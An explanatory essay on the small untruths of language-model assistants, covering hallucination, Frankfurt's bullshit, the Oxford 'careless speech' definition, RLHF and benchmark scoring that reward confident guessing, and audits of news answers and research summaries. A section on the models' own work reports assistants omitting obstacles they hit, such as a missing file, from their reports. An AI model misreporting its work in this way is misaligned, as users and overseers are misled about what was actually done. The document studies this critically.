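# Careless speech, bullshit and other names for the small untruths of language models

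## What small untruths are, and the ideas needed to discuss them

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and people use them to look things up, summarise documents and get advice. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are slightly wrong, too confident, or accurate in every sentence and misleading as a whole. A small untruth is an error, overstatement or omission that causes no noticeable harm on its own. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several names for it, including "hallucination", "bullshit" and "careless speech", and disagree about which fits.

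Six invented answers give an idea of the range:

- (A) A user asks for a short biography of a living scholar. Everything in it is right except the birthplace.
- (B) A medical paper reports that a drug "reduced symptoms in this trial". The assistant's summary has "reduces symptoms".
- (C) Asked what caused the First World War, an assistant sets out one school's explanation as the whole account.
- (D) Asked about an investment, an assistant answers that "the fund has shown strong returns". The returns are real. So is the high risk, which the answer leaves out.
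- (E) A reading list of ten articles contains one that does not exist.
- (F) Asked when a minor bridge opened, an assistant gives the right year in a flat declarative sentence. The year was a guess.

The wrong birthplace example resembles a real case. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) prints a pirate-style biography of one of its authors, which ChatGPT 3.5 generated in August 2023 and which gets his place of birth wrong. The fund example is adapted from one in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The bridge example is awkward because its answer is true, so any definition that requires a falsehood will exclude it.

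### Why fluent text can be wrong

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes how probable each possible next token is. The program picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from the philosopher Fisher (2024), the next word after "The dog barks at the" might be "cat" or "postman". This basic loop doesn't check sentences against the world, although some assistants add a web search. The model still produces true sentences because the training text pairs France with Paris far more often than with Berlin.

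*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models learn some kinds of facts better than others by comparing spelling with birthdays. A model can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but a thousand people's birthdays don't help it predict the next person's. The paper proves that, for facts without patterns, the share of wrong answers after the first stage of training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus some correction terms. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, one should expect errors on at least a fifth of them, even if every sentence in the training text is true. One correction term measures miscalibration, which is roughly the gap between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. A model that always produced "I don't know" would avoid these errors,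 but it would be a bad predictor of text.

An invented date is as grammatical as a real one. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one had been right by luck, it would have been a case of answer F.

Models may carry some trace of their own uncertainty. Wachter and colleagues write that models have no internal conception of confidence, but Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answer is accurate. At least part of the problem is that the wording of the answer doesn't reflect this information.

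A raw model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes three stages. First, developers train the model on good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

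Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the last stage does to a habit that raters happen to like. In the ideal case the new probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward and β expresses how hard the developers push. Answers with a higher reward gain weight exponentially. So a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the base model's answers, it tends to go together with a high value of that exponential factor. Shapira and colleagues are interested in sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's false belief. But their theorem covers any trait that one can score within fixed limits, and an assertive tone is surely one.

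The evidence that raters reward an assertive tone is less settled than the mathematics. According to *The Polite Liar*, raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. Wachter and colleagues cite experiments in which raters found assertive answers more believable, but add that more research is needed on how strong and general this effect is. Kalai and colleagues report that RLHF has also reduced some errors, such as the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

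The tests developers use to judge their models also encourage guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use a scheme like this.

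Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured something close to the combined effect. They tested five modest-sized open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows the first stage. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. Right answers at that level also became more common, so part of the change is a general rise in token probabilities, but the share of these answers that were wrong grew. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, 38 of 1,444 such answers were wrong before post-training (2.6%) and 596 of 5,592 after it (10.7%). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training can damage calibration even where accuracy improves. "Confidence" in these studies means the probability that the model assigns to its own words. Readers normally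 see only the wording, which can sound more or less certain than that probability.

### Lies, mistakes and two sizes of harm

A liar says what she believes to be false in order to deceive, while someone who makes an honest mistake is trying to get it right. Misinformation is false or misleading content in circulation, whatever the people who spread it believe. Disinformation is misinformation that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive.

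Suppose a human biographer had written the wrong birthplace. It would be a mistake if he misread his source, a lie if he knew better, and disinformation if he planted it in an encyclopaedia as part of a hoax. The sentence would be the same each time, but the biographer's state of mind would differ, and philosophers dispute whether a language model has states of mind. "Misinformation" avoids the problem because it requires no particular state of mind. The term suits the birthplace and the non-existent article well enough, and it can be stretched to cover the fund example, which misleads without stating anything false, but it does not fit the correct guess about the bridge.

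Untruths also differ in the harm they do. Wachter and colleagues begin with acute harms, which have an identifiable victim, such as when an assistant recommends eating glass or, in a widely reported case, ChatGPT fabricates reports of sexual harassment by a law professor. The law already has categories for injury and defamation. Small untruths mostly leave each reader with a slightly false belief, which Wachter and colleagues call the harm of being misinformed. They also argue that many such beliefs erode a society's shared knowledge over time, but this claim about accumulation needs separate evidence.

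The same answer can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how it affects its readers. If a retired teacher puts her savings into the fund and loses them, the missing risk warning has done acute harm to one person. If ten thousand people read the answer and only come to think slightly too well of the fund, no particular victim can be identified.

### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

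*On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005), an essay first published in 1986, describes a way of speaking that is neither a lie nor an honest mistake. Frankfurt's main example is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that has been run over. He was disgusted, because she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that this reaction is absurd, if it happened that way, but he thinks it points to something real. Pascal was not lying, because she did feel bad, and she had not made an honest mistake, because she was not trying to be accurate. She described how things were without caring whether the description was correct. Frankfurt considers this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

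Frankfurt also treats concealment as part of bullshit. The liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides that he wants us to believe something he thinks is false, while the bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him. When friends in a "bull session" try out opinions that nobody will hold them to, their indifference is in the open, so Frankfurt does not count the talk as bullshit.

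On Frankfurt's account, bullshit can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. The correct guess about the bridge could therefore be bullshit, if it was made with indifference to the truth. Bullshit can also be carefully written. Frankfurt takes some of his clearest cases from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people work hard on every word. In this, his idea differs from "careless speech", the term that Wachter and colleagues use for factual text that seems authoritative but has certain defects.

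Frankfurt's best-known claim is that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". A liar must think he knows the truth, and he shapes his falsehood to fit around it, which shows a kind of respect for it. A bullshitter ignores the truth, and Frankfurt thinks that somebody who does this often enough may lose the habit of attending to how things are. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it. It is also a claim about damage to the speaker. Anyone who wants to apply it to assistants has to show that something similar happens to their readers, which *On Bullshit* does not do.

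His explanation of why there is so much bullshit applies more easily to language models. He writes that people produce it whenever circumstances require them to talk about things they do not know. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" comes close to requiring this of a model.

Later philosophers wanted something tidier. Fisher reports a summary of Frankfurt's view by the philosopher Stokke, in four conditions:

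1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She means to hide from her audience that she is bullshitting.
4. What she says cannot be bullshit and a lie at once.

Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether that is true (perhaps the town owes everything to its natural resources). He also does not care whether his listeners are convinced, but he does want them to think he is speaking sincerely.

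The second condition looks the weakest. It fits the politician, but an advertiser usually wants the public to believe that the product is good, and advertising is one of Frankfurt's own model cases. Critics have offered counterexamples to all four conditions. Some would define bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence, others as indifference to inquiry or too little concern for the audience, and some doubt that any single definition will do. Fisher points out that all of these views rest on the assumption that the bullshitter has a mind. To apply the word to a language model, one must either credit the model with something like attitudes or loosen the definition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, for instance, drop the intention to deceive for what they call "soft bullshit".

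### What depends on the name

Wachter and colleagues quote a writer who had caught ChatGPT citing the wrong rule of judicial conduct and attributing words to an official comment that did not contain them. He was unsure whether to call this "making up facts" or "hallucinating an output". Names matter because they affect which untruths people count. Liang and colleagues observe that a half-truth like the one about the fund is neither a hallucination nor sycophancy, so a tally of only those two would miss it. They classify it as paltering, the use of literally true statements to create a false impression.

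The same name can refer to different measurements. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, uses "hallucination rate" for how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge. The best of the leading models scored 28% by that measure in November 2025. In 2026, the lowest rate on the same test was 1%, scored by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. A model with a rate that low rarely guesses, but it may still know very little. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's own published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% between two snapshots of its launch page, taken about two hours apart, after what OpenAI described as fixes to the numbers.

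The choice of name also affects who gets blamed. "Hallucination" suggests a malfunction, for which nobody is responsible. "Bullshit" most obviously accuses the speaker, although Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 post on a linguistics blog, uses the phrase "bullshit by proxy". Wachter and colleagues hold the companies responsible. They say explicitly that care is a human matter and that careless speech results from decisions by those who design and sell the models.

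The choice of remedy tends to follow from how the problem is described. If the problem is guessing, better scoring seems to be the remedy. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that announce a threshold *t*, deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and give zero for "I don't know", so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Such tests would discourage inventing the non-existent article and guessing about the bridge. They would do little about the fund, where there is no wrong answer to penalise. The legal duty that Wachter and colleagues want to impose on providers would at least cover that case, because their list of defects includes answers that are correct but leave out vital context.

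## How often current assistants make small errors

Two audits from 2025 counted faults in two tasks that people give to assistants, answering questions about the news and summarising scientific papers. Both totals include many faults other than false statements, so readers have to separate out the false statements to learn much about small untruths.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the news audit with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The organisers took the questions from real searches ("Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?") and did not choose them to provoke mistakes. Each prompt began by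 asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block assistants from their sites lifted the blocks. 271 journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

On each criterion an answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. In all, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of either size. Adding up the counts for the four assistants gives this breakdown:

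| Criterion | Kind of fault | Significant issues | Some issues | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | False or outdated statement | 464 (17%) | 840 (31%) | 2,709 |
| Direct quotes | Altered, invented or misattributed words | 128 (12%) | 291 (28%) | 1,053 |
| Sourcing | Missing, wrong or irrelevant source | 848 (31%) | 673 (25%) | 2,709 |
| Opinion and fact | Someone's view presented as fact | 176 (6%) | 474 (17%) | 2,709 |
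| Editorialising | Value judgement the source did not make | 141 (6%) | 305 (14%) | 2,221 |
| Context | Omission that hinders understanding | 376 (14%) | 839 (31%) | 2,709 |

Only the accuracy and quotes criteria concern outright falsehood. The EBU combines the two and reports significant issues in 20% of answers. Gizmodo gave that figure as 30%, under a headline that assistants get the news wrong 45% of the time. A less prominent figure, the 31% of answers with minor inaccuracies, is the closest to a rate of small untruths. About half of the answers had no factual fault.

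Some of the statements were plainly false. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April (Copilot even gave the date of his death). One Gemini answer wrongly stated that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes. The law banned selling and supplying them, not buying them.

An answer about climate change has the same context fault as the fund example. ChatGPT wrote that, of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to its source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer's numbers are all correct and only the word "analysed" is wrong, but a reader would conclude that climate change had intensified about 11% of the events studied, when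 the source supports 86%.

The sourcing row needs the most caution. It includes answers whose links did not support their claims, but also answers with no link to a specific page, even if what they said was true. Gemini accounts for 483 of the 848 cases. It gave no direct source in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a broadcaster or another outlet in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. The EBU thinks the request to use the broadcaster's material may have caused this, and few ordinary users would make such a request. So Gemini's 76% rate of significant issues of any kind probably overstates how often it misinforms people. It had the fewest significant problems with factual accuracy of the four assistants, 94 in 675 answers compared with 135 in 678 for ChatGPT. About 34% of the other three assistants' combined answers had a significant issue of some kind.

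The results also depend on who did the rating. Across the 23 sets of ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 8% to 40%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between languages, but the EBU accepts that some journalists were probably stricter than others. The raters also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. CBC/Radio-Canada, one of the participants, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names prevents raters from favouring one of the four, but not from judging all of them too harshly.

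The choice of the 30 questions affects the total at least as much. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The audit didn't rate journalists' answers to the same 30 questions, so it can't show that assistants do worse than the press. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make these types of errors, and points out that they have procedures for correcting them.

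The EBU (2025) study can be roughly compared with an earlier BBC round, which rated the same four assistants on answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-rated answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers respectively, and the product versions changed between them. The EBU has said it wants to continue the work on a rolling basis, but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now several generations old.

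### Summaries of research

Changing "reduced symptoms in this trial" to "reduces symptoms", as in answer B, broadens the claim without necessarily making it false. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted changes of this type in 4,900 summaries from ten models. The four older models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals, while the six newer ones summarised only the 100 medical abstracts. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles.

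A conclusion counted as broad if it was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". The present tense counted because the past tense would have limited the conclusion to the people studied. Two experts coded every text, and a third person who did not know where the texts came from coded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa (a measure that corrects for agreement by chance) between 0.79 and 0.95.

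Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt asked only for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 19 of Claude 2's. ChatGPT-4o broadened the claims of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

Peters and Chin-Yee express these differences as odds ratios, which make them look larger than the counts do. Odds are the number of texts with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one. Their regression puts the odds for LLaMA 3.3 at 39 times those for the original abstracts, while the share of texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. Their division between good and bad models is also less clear than it looks. They count ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 broad summaries, as significantly different from the abstracts (p = 0.047), but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with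 40 (p = 0.064). Neither model meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 given in their methods section. The gaps for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 are much larger and don't depend on which threshold is used.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made matters worse, raising the odds of a broad conclusion to 1.9 times those with the plain request. DeepSeek went from 46 broad summaries to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested it. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a typical setting.

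Unlike the news audit, this one had a human baseline. NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors, had published expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The expert summaries were not significantly more or less likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in those by the experts. Journal Watch is a demanding baseline because its writers are specialists writing for specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse. This part of the study did not include Claude.

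A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They treated the original text as the standard, so a true statement could count as an error if it was broader than the original. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek's summary has "is associated". Another abstract reported that surgeons could perform a vascular procedure safely and successfully in patients who had run out of conventional options. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure "safe and effective", which is a claim about whether patients benefit. Both changes count equally, though the first would mislead few doctors. The study is good evidence that many models of early 2025 made broader claims than the texts they summarised, but much weaker evidence about how often those claims were untrue.

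### Guessing

Neither audit shows whether an error was a guess or an honest misreading, since both looked only at the finished text. The EBU did find that assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. A test that separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance gives better evidence of the habit behind answer F, which states a guessed year as fact.

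Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is such a test. It asks for facts from business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering, and the version introduced in October 2026 has 3,000 questions with open answers. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. In late 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The same firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

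A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If *a* is the share of all questions answered correctly, *n* the net score as a fraction and *h* the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is *h*(1 − *a*). Therefore

$$n = a - h(1-a), \qquad a = \frac{n+h}{1+h}$$

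Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, for a net score of 54. Opus 5.5 answers about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly, for a net score of 48. It therefore gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. When Opus 5.5 gives an answer, it is wrong roughly one time in five, compared with one in fourteen for Carbon. Opus 5.5 might still be a sensible choice for someone who checks every answer, but it is the worse choice for someone who checks none.

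These are rates for hard questions. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, cites several studies in which models fabricated more about subjects that were rarer in their training text. Everyday questions should therefore produce fewer errors. The rate measures errors of recall, so it is a poor guide to how an assistant performs when it looks things up, and it does not measure whether a summary keeps to its source. A lucky guess counts as correct, so answer F would not add to the rate. A low rate also does not prove that a model knows much, since a very small model had a rate of 1%.

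Why would a capable model guess so much? Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of the tests that developers compete on. While wrong answers cost nothing, a guess with any chance *p* of being right beats "I don't know". Now let a wrong answer cost *c* points, with one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining as before:

$$E[\text{guess}] = p - (1-p)\,c$$

Guessing has a positive expected score only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Setting *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t* gives *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose to make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model is 40% sure of the year the bridge opened, guessing would then score 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so it should abstain. At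 80%, guessing would score 0.2 points on average, so it should answer.

Invented numbers illustrate the effect on a league table. Two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Ordinary scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers, so the guesser wins by 70 to 60. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, the guesser loses by 40 to 60. AA-Omniscience's net score uses this penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

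Kalai and colleagues don't want another specialised test for hallucination, because the many ordinary tests would outweigh it. They want the main tests to include penalties and state the threshold in the instructions, as some school and university entrance exams already do. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one are just suited to different hidden penalties. Artificial Analysis has moved partway in this direction. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the main index's weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate.

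The algebra is correct, but it only shows what a model that maximises its test score would do. The paper does not measure how much of the guessing in real products comes from this incentive. Raters' preference for confident answers could also encourage guessing, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists both causes.

### Untruths about the model's own work

As assistants take on longer tasks, they also report on what they have done, and these reports can mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For example, a user who asks for a summary of five contracts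 might receive an accurate summary of four, with no mention of the fifth, and wrongly believe that it covers all five.

Neither an accuracy score nor a hallucination rate would capture these omissions. OpenAI also reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce them, which suggests that the models are able to mention the obstacles. The scoring argument may apply here too, since Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench, which checks whether a change to a program passes a set of tests, among the benchmarks that give no credit for admitting failure. This is a guess, though, and OpenAI's tests do not show whether such scoring caused the omissions.

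### Whether the fault is inevitable

Many writers have argued that hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some minimum rate, which bad scoring then raises. But Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have completed just the first stage of training. Their counterexample is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" for anything else.

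It is also nearly useless, which narrows the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. On this reading, a developer can't have a model that answers everything and never errs, but can choose how often it answers when it is unsure.

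The spread in late 2026 fits that reading. Leading models released within weeks of one another ranged from 4% to 59% on the same definition, which is hard to square with a fixed property of the technology. The rates also move quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave 88% for Google's best model in November 2025, a year before Argon's 4%. The questions changed in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain, though hardly its direction. Nor does less guessing have to cost correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September while accuracy rose slightly. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the newer question set, so it is not evidence of a relapse.)

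Overbroad summaries look avoidable for a similar reason, since Claude 2 drew 19 broad conclusions and LLaMA 3.3 drew 89 from the same medical abstracts. The news audit is less encouraging, because all four assistants had significant issues with accuracy, including quotes, in 18% to 22% of their answers. They could search the web, and many of their errors came from outdated or misread sources. Saying "I don't know" more often would only partly fix these errors.

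## Careless speech: the Oxford definition of 2024

Some faults in assistants' answers have little to do with guessing, such as misreading a source, or reporting it correctly but leaving out the part that matters. In August 2024, Wachter and two colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute proposed the term "careless speech" to cover both these faults and plain errors. Their paper is mostly about whether the law could oblige companies to reduce careless speech, so they had to define it fairly precisely.

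Loosely, careless speech is speech that lacks appropriate care for truth. The full definition has two conditions, one on the form of an answer and one on its content.

### The condition of form

To count as careless speech, a text must respond to a factual prompt and come across to users as authoritative, objective or factually correct. Both requirements are broad. A prompt is factual if answering it takes factual information. A question about the year of President Kennedy's assassination qualifies, and so does a question about the best way to cook a steak, because the answer draws on real cooking techniques even though it is a matter of taste. A request for a limerick presumably doesn't qualify.

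It is enough that an average user would reasonably take the answer to be true, given its form and content, even if it doesn't claim any authority. Wachter and colleagues expect that text will normally pass this test if it makes factual claims without any sign of doubt. Nobody has to work out what the model "believed" or what the company intended, which is an advantage over a word like "lie".

Disclaimers complicate this. Companies warn users about errors, and Microsoft's notice for Bing admitted that responses might "sound convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate or inappropriate", which roughly describes careless speech. If average users read and believed such notices, one could argue that they no longer reasonably expect the truth, so nothing an assistant wrote would count as careless speech. Wachter and colleagues reply, in effect, that the notices are easy to miss and that the same companies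 promote their products as sources of direct answers. That seems right for the users of 2023. But reasonable expectations can change, and Wachter and colleagues leave open whether people will keep believing assistants so readily as the technology becomes familiar.

### The seven defects

An answer that meets the condition of form is careless speech if its content has at least one of these defects:

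- Factual inaccuracies or inventions. ChatGPT 3.5 listed explicit consent as a necessary legal basis for processing personal data under EU law, which also allows other bases.
- Non-representative sources. The answer relies mainly or wholly on one school of thought where there is a well-known debate. A survey of philosophy might cover only Western theories.
- Incompleteness. Everything in the answer is correct but vital context is missing, as with the fund whose high risk goes unmentioned.
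- No sign of uncertainty. The assistant makes a flat statement about something on which its training text had few sources, or on which its answers change from one attempt to the next.
- No references. A user asks which foods interact with a medicine, and the assistant lists five without pointing to any source.
- References with no basis in the texts they name. A model without a search tool produces a bibliography by recombining lists from its training text, and some of the entries may not exist. Web addresses have the same problem, because the training data typically contains the text of a page without its address.
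- Inaccurate summaries of sources. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Bing why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Nobody had ever indicted him. Bing produced a political scandal anyway and linked to a general *Financial Times* story about the troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, having mixed up the two men.

So careless speech need not be false or have hurt anybody. The definition also sets no upper limit on how bad the fault may be. Wachter and colleagues write that they are concerned with subtle inaccuracies that only an expert would detect, but their definition doesn't require subtlety. Anyone who follows British politics would have caught the Johnson error. Advice to eat glass would also meet the definition if it answered a question about diet. Wachter and colleagues set such cases aside because existing law already covers the injuries, so they distinguish careless speech from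 other harmful text by the kind of harm they study.

### Whose care is missing

In "careless speech", "careless" describes the companies, not the language model, just as calling a house's bad wiring careless criticises the electrician. Wachter and colleagues write in a footnote that care is a human concept that one should not attribute to a language model, and they cite the political theorist Joan Tronto, who examines care as a feature of relationships between people. If the word described the model, it might belong with "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting", which Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject as mental metaphors that don't help anyone to understand factual errors.

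The decisions they have in mind are to train models on web text that nobody has consistently checked, and to treat truthfulness as one measure of performance among several, next to helpfulness, efficiency and profit. Companies also adjust the models to the preferences of raters, who may like an assertive tone, and then release them with modest warnings. Russell calls the apparent truthfulness of the results a "happy statistical accident" in *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), the University of Oxford's press release about the paper.

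This is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that language models will inevitably produce careless speech, and that no technical fix can eliminate it while they remain text predictors trained on non-authoritative data. If a fault is unavoidable, how has the company been careless? The best reply is that companies choose to sell this design and choose how hard to work on its faults. The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess, which supports the second point because it suggests that what developers do makes a large difference.

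The name "careless speech" doesn't quite fit the definition, though. It implies that somebody took too little care, but the seven defects are nearly all faults in the finished text, and none depends on how much care anyone took. A company could take every reasonable precaution and still produce careless speech whenever its model gave a wrong birthplace. It could also take no precautions and produce none, as long as its answers happened to be right, complete and well sourced. The name suggests what lawyers call negligence, which depends on the precautions someone took, but the definition is closer to strict liability, which depends on the result.

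### Truth without a theory of truth

Wachter and colleagues decline to choose a theory of truth, although calling a statement factually incorrect seems to require one. On a correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches the facts. A positivist, as they use the word, thinks that truth maps onto a fixed and objective reality, while a constructivist thinks that communities partly make the knowledge they share. They argue that careless speech can occur on any of these views, because the concept concerns how people debate, justify and communicate claims.

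For this they draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a discussion aimed at truth has rules. Participants must not coerce or deceive each other, they must be on an equal footing, and anyone may question a claim. When an assistant cites no sources, its reader has little to question, and can't inspect the training data either, since companies publish limited information about it.

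The approach works well for several of the defects. A positivist and a constructivist can agree that an answer has no references, or that it mentions only one side of a famous dispute, without settling what truth is. It works less well for factual inaccuracy. This hardly matters for birthplaces, but historians may disagree about whether an explanation of the causes of the First World War is an error or a minority view.

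The rest of the paper is not neutral either. Wachter and colleagues object that language models promote a "relativistic, consensus-based approach to truth", because a model tends to repeat whatever appears most often in its training text. They also call a full commitment to ground truth essential to science and education. In machine learning, ground truth usually means the reference answers against which developers check a model, which they complain is a poor substitute for truth. A strict constructivist might ask what is wrong with consensus. The definition still holds, because a one-sided answer is a defect whichever side it takes, but their broader complaint about the technology depends on a view of truth that some readers will not share.

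### The political origin of the phrase

Six years earlier, *Careless Speech* (Hyvönen, 2018) had used the term in a rather different sense, to explain "post-truth politics", a label that commentators were attaching to Donald Trump and the Brexit campaign without clearly defining it. Hyvönen starts from the philosopher Hannah Arendt and her interest in simple factual truths, such as that Germany invaded Belgium in the First World War. Such facts can't decide political questions, but they give people with opposed opinions something in common to have opinions about. Hyvönen compares them to public infrastructure, which restricts where people can go but also lets them meet.

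Like roads, the shared facts need maintenance. Careless speech is speech by someone unconcerned with both truth and the common world that facts support. Hyvönen's examples, in an article for the website E-IR, include the Trump administration's dispute over the size of the inauguration crowd and the adviser Kellyanne Conway's reference to a "Bowling Green massacre" that never happened. Almost anyone could check such claims, and Hyvönen doesn't think they are mainly attempts to persuade. They seize attention and cause confusion, which keeps a normal debate from starting. The opposite of careless speech is what Michel Foucault called fearless speech, telling the truth when it is dangerous to do so.

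Hyvönen distinguishes careless speech from bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Both involve indifference to truth, but Frankfurt's bullshitters choose every word carefully, while Hyvönen's typical careless speaker is an austerity politician who relies on stock phrases like "tightening the belts". The careless speaker also doesn't mind getting caught, as a bullshitter would.

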